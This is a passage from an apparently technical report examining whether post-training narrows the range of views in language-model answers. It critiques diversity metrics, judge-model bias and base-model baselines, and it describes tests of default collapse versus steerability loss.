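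On PRISM, the final Think model's average distance fell by 78 percent, and its Vendi score fell from 4.6 effective answers to 1.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but improved much less. A judge model preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's 52 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the final Think model and 91 percent for the final Instruct model. We would expect this pattern if post-training had mainly removed bad answers, but it is also compatible with a loss of views.

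Metrics can move in opposite directions on creative writing. For the final Think model, lexical diversity (EAD) on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording for much the same content. That may be right, but repetition within a story lowers EAD, as does repetition between stories. A base model that gets stuck repeating a paragraph would score low, and the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer was long enough to allow many repetitions. Some of the rise could therefore come from fewer such loops. An investigator could check this by computing EAD for each story separately.

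The fall on PRISM is also weaker evidence about opinions than it looks. The embedding distances came from the original all-mpnet-base-v2, which Ghafouri and colleagues retrained to separate opposing stances, so answers that disagree may count as nearly alike.

The study's logical-diversity score gives little further information about stance. A score of 1 means that answers are neutral toward each other on average, and a higher score means that they contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Instruct model's stances became more uniform. But their program pairs sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, and so on. If one answer gives the case for a policy first and another gives the case against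 it first, the program can find contradictions between them even if they reach the same conclusion.

They acknowledge the main limitation, that their metrics "cannot determine which perspectives are lost". They point out that a model's answers could stay varied while dropping viewpoints, or seem to lose most of their variety while keeping the stances that matter most. Neither they nor Lake and colleagues have settled how post-training affects views on contested questions. Coding the stances of the Olmo 3 answers on PRISM would help answer this more than another diversity score would.

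### Separating removed errors from narrowing

Where answers have a key, discarding the wrong ones shows how much of the fall in average embedding distance comes from removing errors. The share that remains is

remaining share = (fall among correct answers) / (fall among all answers).

The table applies this to the averages that Karouzos and colleagues report for the base model and the final Think model.

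| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Think, all answers | Think, correct only | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |

These shares are higher than the paper's, which are 57 to 64 percent for the maths tasks, 38 percent for MBPP and 83 percent for IFEval. The paper's figures may average over more checkpoints. The difference changes the conclusion for MBPP, where removed errors explain most of the fall by the calculation here but less than half of it by the paper's.

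The filter can also cause the two models to be compared on different problems. The calculation needs at least two correct answers to a problem, which a weak base model rarely produces on hard problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, the paper attributes over 90 percent of the fall to removed errors. But in its repeated-sampling results, the base model solved only 14 percent of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. If the filter used the same runs, the base model's figure comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest ones. A fairer calculation would use only problems on which both models gave at least two correct answers.

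Narrowing can remove correct answers too. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final Think model's average distance fell by 79 percent. Better quality control can't explain this narrowing, because accuracy also fell, from 10.0 to 8.6 percent, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5 to 19.3 percent.

### A filter for questions without a key

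Answers to a contested question can be filtered for relevance, though not for correctness. In the car-ban example, dropping the answers coded "other" lowers the base model's diversity from 3.6 effective categories to 2.65 and leaves the aligned model's at 1.7. Those answers therefore account for about half of the measured drop in diversity between the two models.

The other half could reflect merging or a loss of views, and the filter can't distinguish between them. The argument counts favour merging, because 18 aligned answers include the case against the ban, compared with 8 base answers. An investigator would still have to check whether those 18 answers contain the same arguments as the 8 base answers. If the base answers opposed the ban because of disabled drivers, lost trade and civil liberties, and the aligned answers mention only lost trade, two arguments have been lost even though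 more answers include the case against the ban.

The filter drops refusals along with off-topic text, but a real study should keep the refusals. It also keeps poor answers that take a side, so an answer like "No, because no" from the base model would pass.

### When the quality judge has a view

The obvious fix is to have a language model or a reward model score each answer and keep only the high-scoring ones. On contested questions, this can build a preference for one kind of answer into the result.

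Suppose a judge fails every one-sided answer as poor. In the car-ban example, the base model keeps two answers and the aligned model keeps seventeen, all of them "both". Each model has one effective category, so the analysis would attribute the entire fall in diversity to the removal of bad answers. A judge with the opposite taste, who fails balanced answers as evasive, would keep fourteen base answers and three aligned ones. The effective number of categories would be 2.0 for the base model and 1.9 for the aligned model, so the narrowing would again almost vanish. Both analyses would look careful, but they would measure the judge's taste rather than the quality of the answers.

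Real judges could easily have such preferences, because the human choices that train a reward model may reflect agreement with an answer as well as its quality. If the same preferences shaped the aligned model, the judge will score the changes from post-training as improvements, whatever they are. We can't tell from the 94 percent preference for Olmo 3 Think's answers on PRISM whether it came from their clarity, length or stance. Karouzos and colleagues warn that such judgments have known limitations on value-laden tasks and treat them as supplementary.

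An investigator can test a judge before using it as a filter:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same question, one for each side, that people from both sides rate as equally clear and well argued.
2. Have the judge score every answer without seeing its pair.
3. Average the difference in score between the two sides. It should be close to zero on each topic as well as overall, because a lean toward yes on one topic can cancel a lean toward no on another.
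4. Repeat the test with pairs of one-sided and balanced answers that people consider equally good of their kind.

If a judge fails either test, it's safer to ask it only whether the text addresses the question and makes sense. This misses some bad answers, but it gives the judge's own view on the subject less influence over the rating.

### Comparing diversity at equal quality

A single pass mark for quality also ignores how far above or below it each response falls. Wang and colleagues instead plot diversity against quality, sampling each model at several temperatures to trace a curve. They pair each of 11 diversity metrics with each of 2 quality metrics, which gives 22 plots per task.

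BACo writes one answer with two models, using a simple rule at each step to choose whether the base model or the aligned model supplies the next token. One rule uses the base model when its most likely token has a low probability, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. Adding a second rule, which assigns punctuation and formatting to the aligned model, produced the best results.

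If a narrowing meant that the aligned model had lost only bad answers, adding back the base model's choices should lower quality whenever it raises variety. In one test with the Llama 3.1 70B pair, Wang and colleagues set BACo to match the average reward score of the aligned model alone under min-p, an ordinary sampling method. About 15 percent of BACo's outputs were clearly varied (a similarity below 0.6), compared with 8 percent for min-p. At least some of the lost variety could therefore be restored without lowering measured quality.

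The result depends on how quality is measured. In a separate comparison, BACo and the aligned model had almost identical automatic quality scores, 5.85 and 5.93. Human raters saw a clear difference on one of the two prompt sets, where they rated BACo's outputs 4.04 out of 5 on average and the aligned model's 2.83. The second quality metric in the main experiments was perplexity under the aligned model, which gives better scores to text to which that model assigns high probability. If post-training has made "no" unlikely, a well-argued "no" may score badly for that reason alone.

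The tasks were general instructions, everyday dialogue and stories, so we don't know whether the same holds for opinions. For contested questions, the plot needs a quality axis that has passed the judge tests and a diversity axis such as the effective number of positions or arguments. Plotting both counts would help, because merging should lower the curve for positions without lowering the one for arguments.

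### Views missing by default and views out of reach

So far, this report has discussed only answers to neutrally worded questions. In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues named two kinds of narrowing. Default collapse means that a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss means that instructions to take another perspective work less well, or work only when they are unusually forceful. Answers to neutrally worded questions can reveal default collapse but not steerability loss.

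To study both, they deliberately trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of a disagreement. The questions came from CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas in which each of two actions reflects one end of a cultural-value scale. There are six scales, and they trained a separate copy of each model toward each end, for twelve runs per model. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

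Each model was tested in three ways at regular points during training. In the default condition, it just answered the question. In the steering condition, the prompt stated one end of the scale as a principle for the model to follow. In the recognition condition, the model only had to pick which of two answers matched that principle. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model got it right for both ends of the scale.

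With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and fell more gradually. It also fell with DPO and RLHF, and fell further when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. For a time, therefore, a model defaulted to one side but could still take the other on request. Testing only the default during that period would not have shown how much steerability was left.

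Most steering failures occurred alongside recognition failures. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" failures because the model apparently couldn't identify the answer the instruction called for. In the rarer "won't" failures, the model recognised the right answer but didn't give it.

It may be too strong to say the models can't recognize both ends. Because a question counts only if the model is right for both ends, random guessing would score about 25 percent. The final Llama 3.1 models scored close to zero on recognition, and a score that low requires choosing the same side almost every time, whatever the question asks. This looks more like a habit of picking the trained answer in any multiple-choice question than a loss of knowledge. The models' free-form writing held up longer, which fits this interpretation.

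A further experiment suggests that the knowledge survived. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama 3.1 models on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, and the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, because the views returned after so few training steps, they had probably been inaccessible to users rather than erased from the model.

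The experiments don't show how much steerability ordinary post-training removes. At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already a finished assistant, and the training signal was far more one-sided than a developer would normally use. Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean to characterise deployed models. Their results do show, though, that measuring only a model's default behaviour isn't enough to establish that it has lost a view.

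### Asking for each view

The extra test is to sample both models again, this time requesting each view:

1. List the positions on each question, using the same codes as for the neutral answers.
2. Write a request for each position, such as "Write the best case against banning private cars from city centres." Use several wordings, some gentle and some forceful.
3. Draw the same number of answers for each request as for the neutral question.
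4. Mix the answers, hide the requests, and code each answer's position.
5. Report how often each model gave the position requested, separately for each position and each strength of wording.

Suppose the aligned model in the car-ban example, which gave an outright "no" in one of 20 answers to the neutral prompt, argues against the ban in 19 of 20 answers when asked to (95 percent interval roughly 75 to 100 percent). Its default is narrow, but it can still give the view. If it does so in only 4 of 20 answers (interval 6 to 44 percent) and otherwise writes balanced ones, the view is hard to obtain. If it argues against the ban only after a forceful request, the result falls between these two cases, and many real users would never make such a request.

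A model could write a feeble case for a side it was trained to disfavour, even if it takes the requested position. People who hold the view should therefore rate how well the answer represents it, without knowing which model wrote it. The investigator can also count how many of the arguments in the base model's "no" answers appear in the requested ones. Many aligned models end a one-sided essay with a paragraph for the other side, so the investigator should decide in advance how to code it.

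The base model may not follow instructions, so a title and the opening line of an essay usually work better. The title could be "Why our city should not ban cars". The aligned model should also write from the same opening. If the base model can complete the essay but the aligned model can't write it from either the opening or the instruction, post-training is the likely cause. If neither model can, the view was probably missing before post-training.

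When a request fails, a recognition test may help explain why. The investigator shows the model two finished answers, asks which one argues against the ban, and repeats the question with the order reversed. If the model identifies the right answer but doesn't write one like it when asked, it is probably declining to.

### Whether the base model is a fair standard

All these tests measure a change relative to the base model. Calling that change a loss assumes the base model's mix of answers was worth keeping.

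There is a reasonable case for using the base model as the reference. It is the only comparison that shares the aligned model's architecture and pretraining, so it isolates what the developers changed afterwards. Its mix of answers comes from text that a very large number of people wrote and, unlike survey data, is available for every question. Nobody chose its opinions one by one. If a view was common in the base model and disappears after post-training, the developers' data or methods are responsible, and it's fair to ask them why.

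The case against using the base model as the standard for representation is that web text gives more weight to people who post often than to people who don't, and more to English than to most other languages. Developers also filter and reweight the data, so a base model doesn't simply mirror the web. As Lake and colleagues point out, views that are missing from the base model are an important source of under-representation, and no comparison with the base model can reveal them.

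The base model's mix of answers also depends on the prompt. The same question may draw one set of opinions as the title of a student essay and another as a forum post, and the URIAL prompt alone made Llama 2's stances more consistent. The base model therefore has a different distribution for each format rather than a single one to preserve. An investigator can check how much this matters by measuring the distance between the base model's answers in two reasonable formats. If that distance is as large as the distance to the aligned model, the base model is too unstable to serve as a standard on that question.

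A more basic objection is that the two models do different jobs. Each sample from a base model imitates one author, and one author usually takes one side. An assistant that randomly argued for a car ban to one user and against it to the next would match the base model well. Many people would consider that a fault, especially if each user saw only one of the answers.

Moving away from the base model can bring an aligned model closer to public opinion. Suppose the base model's one-sided answers split 57 to 43 in favour of a car ban, the aligned model's split 40 to 60, and respondents to a good survey split 35 to 65. The aligned model has moved 17 points from the base model, reducing the gap with public opinion from 22 points to 5. Someone who used the base model as the standard would report this shift as a bias, although it is an improvement when measured against the survey.

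Dierking and colleagues propose a third standard, which is a target that the developer sets openly. The target q(s) states how often each perspective s should appear. They maximise the usual reward while keeping the model's perspectives close to the target, and show that the ideal result is

p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η).

Here p₀(s) is the share that perspective s would have after ordinary reward training, β is the weight of the reward, as before, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. The ∝ sign means the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. The mix of answers within each perspective is the same as it would be after ordinary reward training.

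In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and a reward gap of 0.1, β = 50 gave the favoured answer a 99.3 percent share. Adding an even target with η = 10 would lower its share to 70 percent, and no value of β could raise it above 73 percent. In a preliminary test, a practical version of the method moved a Llama 3 model's stances closer to the target on one value scale, while the model learned to favour one end of another scale.

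A published target would give evaluators a definite standard to check models against and make the value judgment visible, but it wouldn't settle who should choose the target. An even split between two sides can be as contestable as the split found in web text, particularly when the evidence or the public leans heavily one way.

The target also has to specify whether variety should appear within each question or across many. In their practical version, Dierking and colleagues pool stances over all the prompts that involve a given value. They argue that this is the more natural goal, because a target for each prompt would make the model change its stance when someone repeats a request. A model could meet the pooled target by always favouring individual choice on half the questions and always favouring the group on the other half. Every diversity metric computed prompt by prompt would then show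 an almost complete collapse, even though the model was doing what its developers intended.
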